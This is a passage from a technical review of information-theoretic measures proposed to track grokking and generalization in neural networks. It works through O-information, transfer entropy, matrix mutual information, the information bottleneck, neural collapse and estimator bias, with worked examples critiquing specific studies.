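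There is also a problem with treating positive O-information as a sign of success. Suppose a classifier is perfect and its three classes are equally common. One output is always 1 and the others are 0. Each output alone has 0.918 bits of entropy. Any two outputs determine the third, so every pair has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and so do all three together. The O-information is then

1.585 + 3 × (0.918 − 1.585) ≈ −0.42 bits

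A perfect three-class classifier is therefore synergistic by this measure. Small independent errors in the scores don't change this as long as the 0s and 1s remain distinguishable. With 97 equally common classes, as in addition modulo 97, the same calculation gives about −5.2 bits.

The positive value may even come from the failure on bags. If the classifier treats every image as a dress or a sneaker, and the bag score rises and falls with one of the other two scores, then all three encode the same distinction. In the ideal case, they are three copies of one bit, which have an O-information of +1 bit.

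The satellite classifier could have a negative value for the opposite reason. It got about 90% of the grapevine samples and almost 80% of the olive samples right in training, compared with roughly 50% and 35% in testing. Its scores may have come fairly close to separating three classes on the training samples, and scores that do so have negative O-information. The sign would then reflect how many classes the model separates, whether or not it generalizes. Researchers could test this possible explanation by repeating the experiment with three kinds of clothing that the classifier can learn equally well.

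The paper does not make clear which samples went into the estimate. It defines T as the total number of training steps, but T should be the number of images if the aim is to measure how the scores vary together at one sweep. An estimate over training steps would instead describe how the scores drift together over time. The paper also does not specify whether the scores come from training or test images. If they come from test images, the explanation for the satellite data is weaker, because the classifier separated those classes poorly on test samples.

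### Transfer entropy between classes

The same researchers asked whether the weights for one class influence the weights for another during training. They used transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one series helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past already provides:

TE(X → Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and past of X)

The series here are magnetizations, numbers between −1 and +1 measured at every sweep for each pixel and class. In the two-class study, positive values in the trained classifier traced the shape of the object. The researchers computed the transfer entropy for all 36 × 36 pairs of pixels and averaged the results.

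The weights for sneakers formed a few sweeps before those for dresses. Transfer entropy from sneakers to dresses was higher than between the corresponding classes in the satellite data. The difference was about 1.52 standard deviations at delays of two and three sweeps.

The researchers call this a statistically significant causal influence, which is too strong. The usual threshold is a z-score of 1.96, and the highest of the 60 values in their table (six directions at ten delays) is 1.52. The z-score at a delay of two sweeps rose to 2.78 when they kept only strongly magnetized pixels, but that is one more comparison among many. The spread also describes differences between pairs of pixels within single models, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

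Even a much larger value would not establish a cause. Sneakers are easier to recognize at low resolution, so their weights might settle first and predict the dress weights without affecting them. The printed formula for the estimate also conditions on the next value of the target series, whereas the definition of transfer entropy conditions on its past. If the code does the same as the printed formula, the reported values are not transfer entropies.

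### Redundancy in other networks

*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) collects several other independent reasons to associate redundancy with good performance. Wide networks tend to form groups of nearly identical neurons, and removing randomly selected neurons from the middle layers of pretrained networks reduces accuracy on later tasks only slightly. A network that spreads the same information over many neurons can tolerate the loss of some of them.

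These findings concern networks that already perform well, so they do not show that redundancy increases when a network begins to generalize. A network could also store memorized answers redundantly. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes this in Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recover them from incomplete or noisy versions. The researchers trained networks of 100 neurons to maximize redundancy, and these networks memorized every pattern they were given, up to about 1.59 patterns per neuron. Redundancy was high up to that limit, but beyond it recall dropped sharply and small amounts of synergy appeared.

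Redundancy was therefore a sign of successful memorization, in a task with no general rule. If the same holds in a network that groks, redundancy could already be high during the plateau, so a high value would not show whether the network had generalized or only fitted its training data.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that link synergy or redundancy to generalization did not measure the same thing.

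| Study | Variables | Quantity | Change as the model generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues (2024) | 10 clusters of hidden neurons | Lowest and highest O-information of any multiplet, rescaled | Synergy falls and redundancy rises during decoupling |
| *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* | 3 output scores | O-information of all three, with its sign | Negative to positive |
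| Rajpal and Goodman | 500 fixed neurons and a three-dimensional summary | Ψ | Falls early, then rises |
| Riedl and Rosas | Hidden layer | O-information of the whole layer, with its sign | Positive to negative (a conjecture) |

The findings in the first two rows agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them. Clauw and colleagues describe a decoupling phase in which redundancy rises as synergy falls, as one would expect if redundancy marked generalization.

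Both claims could be partly right if a network needs synergy only to form the general solution and redundancy dominates afterwards. The two studies cannot confirm this sequence, because the rescaled 2024 curves do not show whether the original values were positive or negative, and the clothing classifier had no plateau during which a general solution could form unnoticed.

The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different parts of the network. A network's hidden neurons and its outputs can have O-information of opposite signs at once. Suppose a perfect three-class network has four hidden neurons that each fully encode the class. These neurons are four copies of a 1.585-bit variable, so their O-information is 2 × 1.585, or about +3.2 bits. The O-information of the three outputs is −0.42 bits, as before. One researcher could correctly call this network redundant based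 on its hidden neurons, and another could correctly call it synergistic based on its outputs.

The balance between synergy and redundancy in large networks also varies with depth. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that measured both between attention heads (units that move information between words) in language models. Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. The pattern held in several families of models and was absent before training. Disabling synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant heads did.

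In the 2022 digit networks, by contrast, synergy dominated in the last layer, but the researchers had included the correct digit among the variables. The language-model study tracked the activity of pairs of attention heads from word to word. With so many differences between the studies, we cannot tell whether the networks themselves are organized differently.

The choice of variables also determines whether synergy and redundancy can rise together. They can in the 2024 study, because the two curves come from different groups of neurons. With three outputs, there is only one group of three, so its O-information can't move towards redundancy without moving away from synergy.

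Rajpal and Goodman measured something different again. The recurrent neurons in their model receive no signals from the layer that learns, so a rise in Ψ cannot mean that training has made these neurons more synergistic. The result is therefore hard to count as evidence for or against a change in the relations between hidden neurons.

To find out whether the claims conflict, researchers would have to apply the same measures to the same network. They could train one network on modular addition with several seeds and track the signed O-information of its hidden layer, the most extreme multiplets and the outputs. A network that has only memorized would answer the training pairs correctly, and its output O-information on those pairs would be close to −5.2 bits if the answers are about equally common. After grokking, it would also answer the test pairs correctly, and the output O-information there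 should also be about −5.2 bits. The rule that successful learning makes outputs redundant would therefore fail on the task researchers have used most to study grokking.

### Interactions between parts of the input

Another line of research seems at first to support the redundancy claim, because it finds that complicated joint patterns go with overfitting. It deals with interactions between parts of an input, such as patches of an image. Researchers hide different combinations of patches and record how confident the network remains in the correct class. In the simplest version, the interaction of a set of patches S is

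I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of patches, and v(T) is the network's confidence when only the patches in T are visible. Suppose the confidence is 0 with two patches hidden, 1 with either one visible and 5 with both visible. Their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, the part of the confidence that requires both patches. The order of an interaction is the number of patches in the set. The full method also includes interactions that need only one of several patches to be visible.

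*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang and Lin, 2024) found that networks learn interactions in two phases. They first weaken medium-order and high-order interactions, leaving mainly low-order ones, and then learn interactions of gradually increasing order. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) derives the two phases mathematically, and its predictions matched the behavior of real networks. It also suggests using the order of interactions to detect overfitting on individual training examples.

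Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, measured how well interactions of each order carry over to new data. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, in half and trained a copy of the same image-recognition network on each half. An interaction in the first network counted as generalizable if the second network also relied on it. By this test, more than 70% of the total strength of first-order interactions was generalizable, compared with only 32.75% for sixth-order interactions. When they tracked training for longer, medium-order and high-order interactions grew steadily once the network began to overfit.

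Interactions of medium order may generalize worst. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied several image networks and a small language model in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. They took overfitting to start when the gap between training and test loss began to widen. The interactions that appeared after that point were mostly of medium order, with few at either extreme. When they altered a well-trained network to give it features that do not generalize, the new interactions were also mostly of medium order.

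Theory does not settle whether joint patterns help or harm generalization. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that synergistic functions generalize better because they are less sensitive to input noise. This must depend on the definition of synergy, since parity is an extreme case of synergy by the O-information, yet flipping any one input bit always changes its output.

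High-order interactions between inputs are different from synergy between neurons, and either can occur without the other. Suppose ten neurons each respond only when the same three patches are all visible. The network then relies on a third-order interaction, but the neurons are copies of one another and so completely redundant. Now suppose that three neurons each respond to a different patch and the output adds up their activations. All the interactions are then first-order. But if the third patch is bright in exactly those images where one of the first two is bright and the other is dark, the neurons form a synergistic XOR system, with an O-information of −1 bit when the four combinations are equally common.

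The two quantities are also measured differently. Researchers can compute an interaction from a single image by hiding parts of it, while the O-information describes how neurons vary over many inputs. Zhang and colleagues stress that the whole network, not particular neurons, encodes the interactions.

The advantage of low-order patterns also does not carry over to modular addition. A network cannot solve that task from first-order interactions, because neither number alone narrows down the answer on the full table. On a 40% training set, a alone provides 1.3 bits about the answer, but this information depends on which pairs happen to be in the set, so the simplest pattern in the training data does not generalize.

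## The claim that information between layers tracks grokking

The claims about synergy and redundancy concern small parts of a network, such as neurons, clusters of neurons or output scores. Another proposal treats all the activations in a layer as a single variable and measures how much information it carries about another layer, the input or the correct answer. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) measured such a quantity between the first layer and the output and found that it changes sharply just as test accuracy rises.

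### Matrix entropy and matrix mutual information

Shannon entropy is difficult to estimate for a layer with hundreds of neurons. Tan and Huang instead use matrix entropy, which depends on how similar the layer's responses to different inputs are. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the layer's activations for each input as a vector.
2. Scale every vector to length 1.
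3. Take the inner product of every pair of vectors to get an n × n similarity matrix G. An entry of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.
4. Divide G by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

The matrix entropy is then

H(G) = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If the layer responds to every input in the same way, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If the vectors for all n inputs are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is log n. If four inputs form two pairs, with identical vectors within each pair and right angles between the pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the matrix entropy is 1 bit. Matrix entropy reflects how many directions the layer uses, and is closely related to the effective rank, a continuous measure of the number of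 dimensions.

Matrix mutual information compares two layers with similarity matrices G₁ and G₂ for the same inputs:

I(G₁; G₂) = H(G₁) + H(G₂) − H(G₁ ∘ G₂)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. An entry of the product is large only if each layer responds similarly to the two inputs, so the product matrix's entropy serves as a joint entropy.

Suppose the first layer groups four inputs into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, as in the example above. If the second layer groups them the same way, the product is the same matrix, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second layer groups them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}, no two inputs are similar in both layers, so the product has 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. In both cases the result equals the Shannon mutual information between the two groupings. The two quantities can differ when the groups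 are less clean, and real activations rarely form groups this clean.

Tan and Huang's measure compares two variables, each of which is a whole layer. Clauw and colleagues describe it as pairwise mutual information and say that it does not quantify higher-order interactions between neurons. A reader could easily take this to mean mutual information between pairs of neurons.

We can't recover individual neurons from the similarity matrix. If we replace every neuron in a layer with three copies of itself, all the vectors become longer by the same factor. Scaling them to length 1 cancels this change, so the matrix entropy stays the same. But if the original neurons were independent fair bits, the O-information would rise from zero to 1 bit per original neuron. Tan and Huang's results are therefore not evidence for or against redundancy between neurons.

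### Adding noise to the inputs

Tan and Huang add random noise to the training inputs and then compute two measures. Perturbed mutual information is the matrix mutual information between the first layer's features and the network's output, averaged over the noise. In practice, they draw the noise once, compute the value within each batch of examples and average over batches. Perturbed entropy is the matrix entropy of the network's outputs for the noisy inputs.

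The noise comes from their explanation of grokking, in which a network generalizes once small changes to its input stop changing its output much. They prove that if a network fits its training data exactly, its weight norm (the overall size of its weights) and the sharpness of its minimum together limit how quickly its output can change with its input. Test examples close enough to a training example then get the same answer as it does.

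This argument suits images better than modular addition. In the usual encoding, where each number has its own input unit, the closest pairs to (a, b) differ from it in only one number. These pairs always have a different answer from (a, b), so copying the answer of the nearest training pair would give the wrong result.

They tested the measures in two settings:

- On MNIST, they trained a three-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, following the setup of Liu and colleagues. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.
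- On addition modulo 113, they trained a one-layer transformer with 30% of the table, following Nanda and colleagues. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.4.

In both settings, the weight norm began to fall before test accuracy rose, but perturbed mutual information changed sharply at the same time as test accuracy. Tan and Huang conclude that their measure is the better indicator of grokking.

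The new measure tracks test accuracy more closely than the weight norm does, but because it moves at the same time as test accuracy, it gives no advance warning. The weight norm moves earlier, which is an advantage by the definition of a progress measure, even if it does not show exactly when the jump will come. The new measure is useful in practice because it needs only training inputs, so it could indicate generalization without held-out data. For prediction, Tan and Huang propose a separate rule based on how noise affects these measures before training accuracy reaches 100%.

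The comparison is also limited to plotted curves, with no figures for how closely they line up or how much this varies between runs.

The results also do not show that the relation between layers matters, because perturbed entropy, which uses only the output, changed sharply at the jump too. The two measures are identical when the first layer's vectors for different inputs are all at right angles. G₁ then has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so the first and last terms of the formula cancel, leaving only the entropy of the output. Showing that information between layers adds something would require a case where the two measures disagree and the mutual information follows generalization more closely.

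On MNIST, Tan and Huang also measured the information between the noisy outputs and the correct labels. It matched the timing of grokking less closely than the information between layers did. A likely reason is that the network had fitted the training labels long before grokking, so its outputs already contained most of the information about them.

### The information bottleneck

Tan and Huang compare their two kinds of measurement to the quantities in the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good internal representation should keep. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the activations of a hidden layer. The layer should contain as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X beyond that. Formally, it should minimize

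I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much weight to give the label.

In addition modulo 97, for example, identifying one of the 9,409 input pairs takes 13.2 bits, but identifying the answer takes only 6.6. A layer that responds differently to every pair contains 13.2 bits about the input, while a layer that distinguishes pairs only by their answers contains 6.6. Both layers contain all the information about the answer, so the first could discard 6.6 bits without losing anything the task requires.

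Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) review the history of the idea in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks train in two phases: a fitting phase, in which information about the label increased, and a longer compression phase, in which information about the input decreased. A year later Saxe and colleagues found no compression in networks with ReLU activations. Gabrié and colleagues then found that compression can occur with ReLU if the task includes irrelevant information. A later review of this literature concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results.

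Compression does not always accompany better generalization, either. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports correlations between the two over the last 50 epochs of training, across different starting weights and strengths of weight decay, and finds that their sign depends on the network and the dataset. In one small image network, stronger weight decay steadily reduced information about the input, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Whether compression appears to help or hurt therefore depends on the range of weight decay tested. This is also a problem for experiments on grokking, which often vary weight decay.

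### When compression begins

In *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) hypothesize that grokking is the compression phase, so information about the input should start to fall near the end of memorization and stop falling when the network has generalized. They also compare the timing with double descent, in which test loss rises as a model begins to overfit and later falls again. The term usually refers to models of increasing size, but they follow test loss over training steps.

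They trained a network with two transformer layers on two tasks for a million steps, without weight decay:

- Division modulo 96, with 40% of the table as training data.
- Combining permutations of five objects, with half the table as training data. There are 120 such permutations, so the table has 14,400 entries.

The first task is puzzling because 96 is not prime. Only 32 of the numbers from 0 to 95 have an inverse modulo 96, so most divisions have no unique answer. De Mello Koch and Ghosh may have meant division modulo 97, the task Power and colleagues used, which has 96 possible divisors.

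| | Division | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Training error close to zero | About 5,000 steps | Not given |
| Information about the input peaks, test loss begins its second fall | Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps | About 100,000 steps |
| Information settles | About 100,000 steps | Past the midpoint between 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps |

On division, information about the input settled when test accuracy reached its maximum. Adding weight decay made grokking start earlier, and the timing still agreed. Compression began at about the same time in both transformer layers.

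It is unclear from the two tasks whether the start of compression marks the end of memorization or the start of generalization. On division, it coincided with both. On permutations, it coincided with the start of generalization. De Mello Koch and Ghosh describe the two phases as well separated there, but do not give the step at which the network had fitted its training data. If that was much earlier than step 100,000, compression began with generalization, well after memorization ended. That would make compression more interesting as a sign of grokking, but it would contradict their statement that compression begins when training accuracy becomes perfect.

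Their estimator makes the results harder to interpret. They sort each neuron's activations into histogram bins, count how often each bin occurs with each input, and apply the usual formula for mutual information. But each input pair occurs only once in the data, and the network is deterministic, so knowing the pair leaves no uncertainty about the bin. The formula therefore reduces to the entropy of the binned activation, H(T).

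By this estimate, a neuron whose activations are spread evenly over eight bins has 3 bits of information about the input. If its activations later fall evenly into two bins, the estimate drops to 1 bit. This may be because the neuron has stopped responding to irrelevant details. But if the bins span the lowest to the highest activation, a few extreme values could also cause the drop by widening the bins, so that the other activations fall into fewer of them. The estimate therefore depends on the number and placement of the bins, which the paper leaves to its code repository. The paper also does not explain how it combines the values for single neurons into one value for a layer.

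De Mello Koch and Ghosh propose information about the input as a progress measure. They say a progress measure should ideally move in only one direction during training, but this one rises and then falls, so a single measurement cannot show whether a network has passed the peak. They also do not report a network that fitted its training data but never generalized, which would show whether compression happens without generalization. They present the two phases as a plausible hypothesis that their results do not rigorously establish.

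### Variation within a class

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect compression and generalization together. Both depend on how much a network's representations vary among inputs with the same label. In neural collapse, which often occurs late in training, the representations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point. If unseen examples of a handwritten 4 also land close to the point for 4s, the last layer can classify them correctly, and their representations contain little information besides the fact that the digit is a 4.

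The representation here is the input to the last layer. Sakamoto and Sato divide all the vectors by the length of the longest possible one, so that scaling up all the activations together does not change the result. They define the within-class variance V as the average squared distance from the class mean. The population version of V covers all possible inputs, and the empirical version covers only the training examples.

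Their first theorem limits the error on new inputs:

P(error) ≤ Σ_c p(c) Σ_{k≠c} 1 / (1 + m_ck² / V_c)

Here p(c) is the frequency of class c and V_c is its population variance. The distance m_ck is how far the mean of class c lies on the correct side of the boundary between c and k, or zero if the mean lies on the wrong side. The theorem holds for any representation followed by a linear last layer.

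Suppose there are ten classes, and every class mean is 0.5 from each boundary. With a variance of 0.05, each of the nine rival classes adds 1/6 to the bound on the error probability. The total is 1.5, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a variance of 0.005, the bound drops to 9/51, or about 0.18, so accuracy must be at least 82%. Even with low variance, the bound gives no guarantee for a class whose mean is on the wrong side of a boundary.

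The second theorem limits the surplus information about the input. Because information about the input is ill-defined for a deterministic network, Sakamoto and Sato add a little noise with standard deviation σ to the rescaled representation, giving Z. They prove that

I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) = I(Z; X | Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

in nats, where V is the average population variance over the classes. The middle term is the information about the input that remains once the label is known.

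This bound depends heavily on the noise. With V = 0.05, it is 2.5 nats if σ is 0.1 and 250 nats if σ is 0.01. Identifying one of MNIST's 70,000 images takes only about 11 nats, so a bound of 250 doesn't meaningfully limit how much information the network holds about them. The theorem is more useful for showing that surplus information must disappear as V approaches zero at a fixed noise level.

A network can have low variance on its training examples but high variance on new ones. A third theorem limits the gap between the population and empirical variances. For bounded inputs, this bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training examples per class, but it also depends on the sizes of the weights.

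### Why collapse might come late

The remaining step is to explain the delay. Sakamoto and Sato build on work by Jacot and colleagues to prove that, with a learning rate η and weight decay λ, the training error and the within-class variance become small by times of order

τ₁ ~ (1/η) log(1/ε₁) and τ₂ ~ (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂)

where smaller values of ε₁ and ε₂ demand a closer fit and a tighter collapse. Reducing weight decay tenfold leaves the first time unchanged and makes the second ten times longer. If generalization has to wait for the variance to fall, weak weight decay could produce a long plateau.

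This theorem needs much stronger assumptions than the other three:

- The first hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and from the second hidden layer on, no layer is wider than the one before.
- The activation function is smooth and its slope never reaches zero, which rules out ReLU.
- The starting weights satisfy a condition that relates their size to the initial error.
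- Training uses gradient descent on the squared error, with weight decay.

Both times are upper limits. The theorem guarantees collapse by τ₂, but collapse could happen much sooner, so the theorem is consistent with a delay but doesn't prove one. It also gives no limit when weight decay is zero, as it is in de Mello Koch and Ghosh's main experiments. Sakamoto and Sato leave collapse without weight decay to future work.

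In their main experiment, they tested whether the pattern holds outside these assumptions. They trained a four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images, with hidden layers of 200 neurons and starting weights eight times the usual size. In one run with weight decay of 0.01, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88% at step 100,000. Across five random seeds, within-class variance on the training images fell when test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted the training data. Both changes happened earlier with stronger weight decay.

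To estimate the surplus information, they compressed the images and the representations to four dimensions each and used distances between neighboring points. The estimates fell as the variance fell, though slightly later with strong weight decay. Some estimates were negative, which mutual information can't be, so their trend is more meaningful than their values. A second measure of dependence, which compares similarities between samples and doesn't need this compression, followed the variance more closely.

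The same kind of network gave similar results on Fashion-MNIST, but the other architectures did not grok. In a convolutional network, training and test accuracy rose together, and the variance was already low when the network first fitted its data. This fits the theory, which predicts no delay in generalization when collapse is not delayed. In a small transformer on MNIST, however, within-class variance and test accuracy followed different trends. Test accuracy was more closely related to the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. Within-class variance alone is therefore not a reliable sign of generalization. Sakamoto and Sato explain that the class means also have to separate, as their first theorem requires.

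### Two meanings of "redundant information"

Sakamoto and Sato call the surplus I(Z; X | Y) "redundant information". They mean information about the input that is irrelevant to the label, not information that several neurons share. In their sense, even a single neuron contains redundant information if it responds to the slant of a digit. Ten identical neurons that respond only to the correct digit contain no surplus, although they are redundant with one another.

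The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten classes are equally common and the representation collapses completely, while each of 200 neurons still has a different value for each class. The surplus information is zero, but every neuron is a copy of the same ten-valued variable, so the O-information is 198 × log₂ 10, or about 658 bits, the highest possible for 200 such variables. A fall in "redundant information" is therefore compatible with the claim that neurons become more redundant as a network generalizes.

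Clauw and colleagues make a similar connection. They suggest that during the decoupling phase, when synergy falls and redundancy rises, the network is compressing its solution by removing unnecessary interactions. This is still a guess, because they did not measure how much information the layer had about the input.

### Whether collapse comes too early

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found evidence that seems to contradict this account. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of a modular arithmetic table and averaged the results over three seeds. Their measure of collapse fell sharply when the network began to generalize, but it had already started to fall while the network was memorizing.

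Sakamoto and Sato reply that, for each pair of classes, this measure divides the variance within the classes by the squared distance between their means. If the means move twice as far apart while the variance stays the same, the measure falls to a quarter of its value. Learning the training examples separates the means, so the early fall need not reflect any reduction in variance.

Han and colleagues also found that a network can generalize well without collapsing. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and added a term to the training objective that rewarded a higher value of their measure. After a brief drop, the measure rose for the rest of training, and accuracy was as high as without the added term.

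This does not refute Sakamoto and Sato's theorems, which give conditions under which low variance is enough for good accuracy but do not show that it is necessary. The network also did not grok. Since the measure combines variance with distance, the extra term could have raised it partly by moving the class means closer together. A more direct test would keep only the within-class variance high in a network that normally groks and check whether it generalizes later than usual.

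Sakamoto and Sato exclude modular arithmetic because they consider it more like regression than classification, since its answers are ordered numbers. This reason is not convincing, because in the standard setup each answer is a separate class and the network has no information about their order. The first theorem would apply to any such network with a linear last layer, but with many classes its bound is informative only if the variance is very small. With 97 equally common answers and every class mean 0.5 from each boundary, the variance must be below about 0.0026. Han and colleagues used the combined measure, so it remains unclear whether within-class variance falls before or during the jump on modular arithmetic, the task where grokking was first found.

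## Estimating information from a finite set of activations

Mutual information, total correlation and the O-information are all sums and differences of entropies, and calculating an entropy requires the probability of every possible outcome. Researchers have only a list of activations. This is enough for a single neuron, because they can sort its activations into ten bins and count how many fall into each. But the number of bins multiplies by ten with each added neuron, so two neurons need 100 bins, three need 1,000 and ten need 10 billion.

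Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 inputs, so almost all of those 10 billion cells would be empty. Collecting more data is impossible because the task has no other inputs. Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025) note in *FMMI* that, in general, the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Estimators avoid this requirement by assuming something about the shape of the distribution, and each produces different errors when its assumption is false.

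### Binning

The simplest estimator divides each variable's range into K bins, counts the samples in each cell and puts the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. With few samples, some cells stay empty by chance and others get more samples than expected. The distribution then looks more concentrated than it is, so the estimated entropy is too low. On average the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where N is the number of samples and m is the number of cells with nonzero probability.

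The O-information adds some entropies and subtracts others, so these errors partly cancel. For three variables it is

Ω = H(X₁, X₂, X₃) + Σ H(Xⱼ) − Σ H(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

where the last sum runs over the three pairs. If the variables are independent, the true value is zero. All three together have K³ cells, each pair has K² and each variable has K, so the average error is

−[(K³ − 1) + 3(K − 1) − 3(K² − 1)] / (2N) = −(K − 1)³ / (2N) nats

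The error is always negative, which means that independent variables look synergistic. With 10 bins and 10,000 samples it is −729/20,000, or about −0.036 nats. It grows quickly with the number of bins, as these values for 10,000 samples show:

| Bins per variable | Samples per joint cell | Leading error (nats) | Lowest possible O-information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | −0.003 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.036 | −2.3 |
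| 20 | 1.25 | −0.34 | −3.0 |
| 30 | 0.37 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
| 50 | 0.08 | −5.9 | −3.9 |

The last row is impossible because no estimate can fall below the minimum. The formula assumes that each cell receives many samples, so it does not hold when most cells receive none.

*Bias in O-Information Estimation* (Gehlen, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this correction for any number of variables and tests it on simulated triplets with 2 to 50 bins and 500 to 20,000 samples. With 50 bins and 10,000 samples, independent triplets had an average O-information of about −3.11 bits, which is closer to the lowest possible value, −5.64 bits, than to the true value of zero.

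The error was worst when the number of samples N was between K² and K³, enough to cover the pairs but not the triplets. Below K², the estimates of the pair entropies are also too low, and the two errors happen to offset each other. In that range, subtracting the formula's correction makes the estimate worse.

The size and direction of the error also depend on how the variables are related. For three copies of one variable, the error almost disappears once there are more samples than bins. For a triplet in which the third variable is the sum of the other two modulo K, the error is positive, so the triplet looks less synergistic than it is. The relations between neurons change during training, so the error does too, and part of any change in the estimate between checkpoints may come from the estimator.

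Gehlen and colleagues therefore recommend simulating independent variables with the same N and K and using their O-information as the reference instead of zero. They show why with health data from 1,684 people, with each variable sorted into ten bins. The formula above gives an expected error of −0.31 bits for independent triplets. Simulated independent triplets averaged −0.38 bits, and still averaged −0.14 bits after correction. Among more than eight million real triplets, the most common value almost exactly matched the simulated value, so most of the triplets that looked synergistic were probably close to independent.

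Shuffling each neuron's activations separately across the inputs could give a similar reference for a network. This destroys the relations between neurons but keeps each neuron's distribution. Gehlen and colleagues considered shuffling too slow for millions of triplets, but it would be practical for a few groups of neurons in a small network.

Better entropy formulas exist, but they can disagree widely. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly et al., 2025) compares 18 of them. One example estimates a conditional mutual information from 500 samples of a short program that classifies triangles. Simple counting gave 0.004 nats, while the Chao-Shen estimator, which adjusts for outcomes missing from the sample, gave 0.127 nats. The O-information of three variables is a mutual information minus a conditional one, so its estimates are subject to the same kind of disagreement. Across many random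 distributions, Chao-Shen and a related estimator needed the fewest samples to settle near the true value.

Binning is still impractical for larger groups. Ten variables with only three bins each have 59,049 joint cells. Even with all 9,409 inputs of the addition task, the leading error term in the estimated O-information of ten independent variables would be −14.6 nats, while the lowest possible O-information is −8.8 nats.

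### The Gaussian copula

Clauw and colleagues avoided counting cells in their 2024 study by using a Gaussian copula. A copula is what remains of a joint distribution after one removes the shape of each variable's own distribution. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) introduced the estimator for brain recordings in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*. For the O-information, it works like this:

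1. Rank the N values of each variable from lowest to highest and divide each rank by N + 1, which gives numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each number by the point on a standard normal distribution that has that fraction of the distribution below it. For example, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the transformed variables.
4. Put the determinants of this matrix and of its smaller blocks into the entropy formula for normal variables.
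5. Add and subtract the entropies to get the O-information.

For ten variables, the method requires estimating only 45 correlations instead of tens of thousands of cell probabilities. *THOI* (Belloli, Mediano and colleagues, 2025) used it to compute the O-information of every group of three or more among 30 variables, about a billion groups, in under six hours on a laptop.

Sampling error is a much smaller problem here than with binning. The normal formula underestimates the entropy of k variables by about k(k + 1)/(4N) nats, whatever their correlations. The O-information of n variables contains the joint entropy n − 2 times, adds n single entropies and subtracts n entropies of n − 1 variables. Leaving out the common factor 1/(4N), the total shortfall is

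(n − 2)n(n + 1) + 2n − n(n − 1)n = 0

For normal data, then, the leading errors cancel completely.

The main risk is the estimator's assumption that variables are related as in a joint normal distribution, although it assumes nothing about each variable's own distribution. If this assumption is wrong, Ince and colleagues explain, the estimated mutual information is a lower bound on the true value. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with given covariances, so the estimate of the joint entropy is too high. The O-information has no such guarantee because it adds some joint entropies and subtracts others, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

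### Synergy without correlation

The estimator cannot detect a continuous version of XOR. Let X₁, X₂ and Z be independent standard normal variables. Let X₃ have the same magnitude as Z, with a positive sign when X₁ and X₂ have the same sign and a negative sign when they differ. X₃ is then also standard normal, and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are pairwise independent. Any two of their signs determine the third, so the O-information is −1 bit. But pairwise independence makes all the correlations zero and every determinant 1, so the estimate is zero, and more samples do not correct it.

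The same thing happens with modular addition. Any two of a, b and c are independent over the full table, so all three correlations are zero. The copula estimate is therefore zero, although the true O-information is −6.6 bits.

An estimate of mutual information based on correlation can miss a relation even between two neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs the sine of an angle and another the cosine of the same angle, with all angles equally common. Their correlation is zero, so the estimated mutual information is zero, yet knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine. This case is relevant because the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed represents numbers as sines and cosines.

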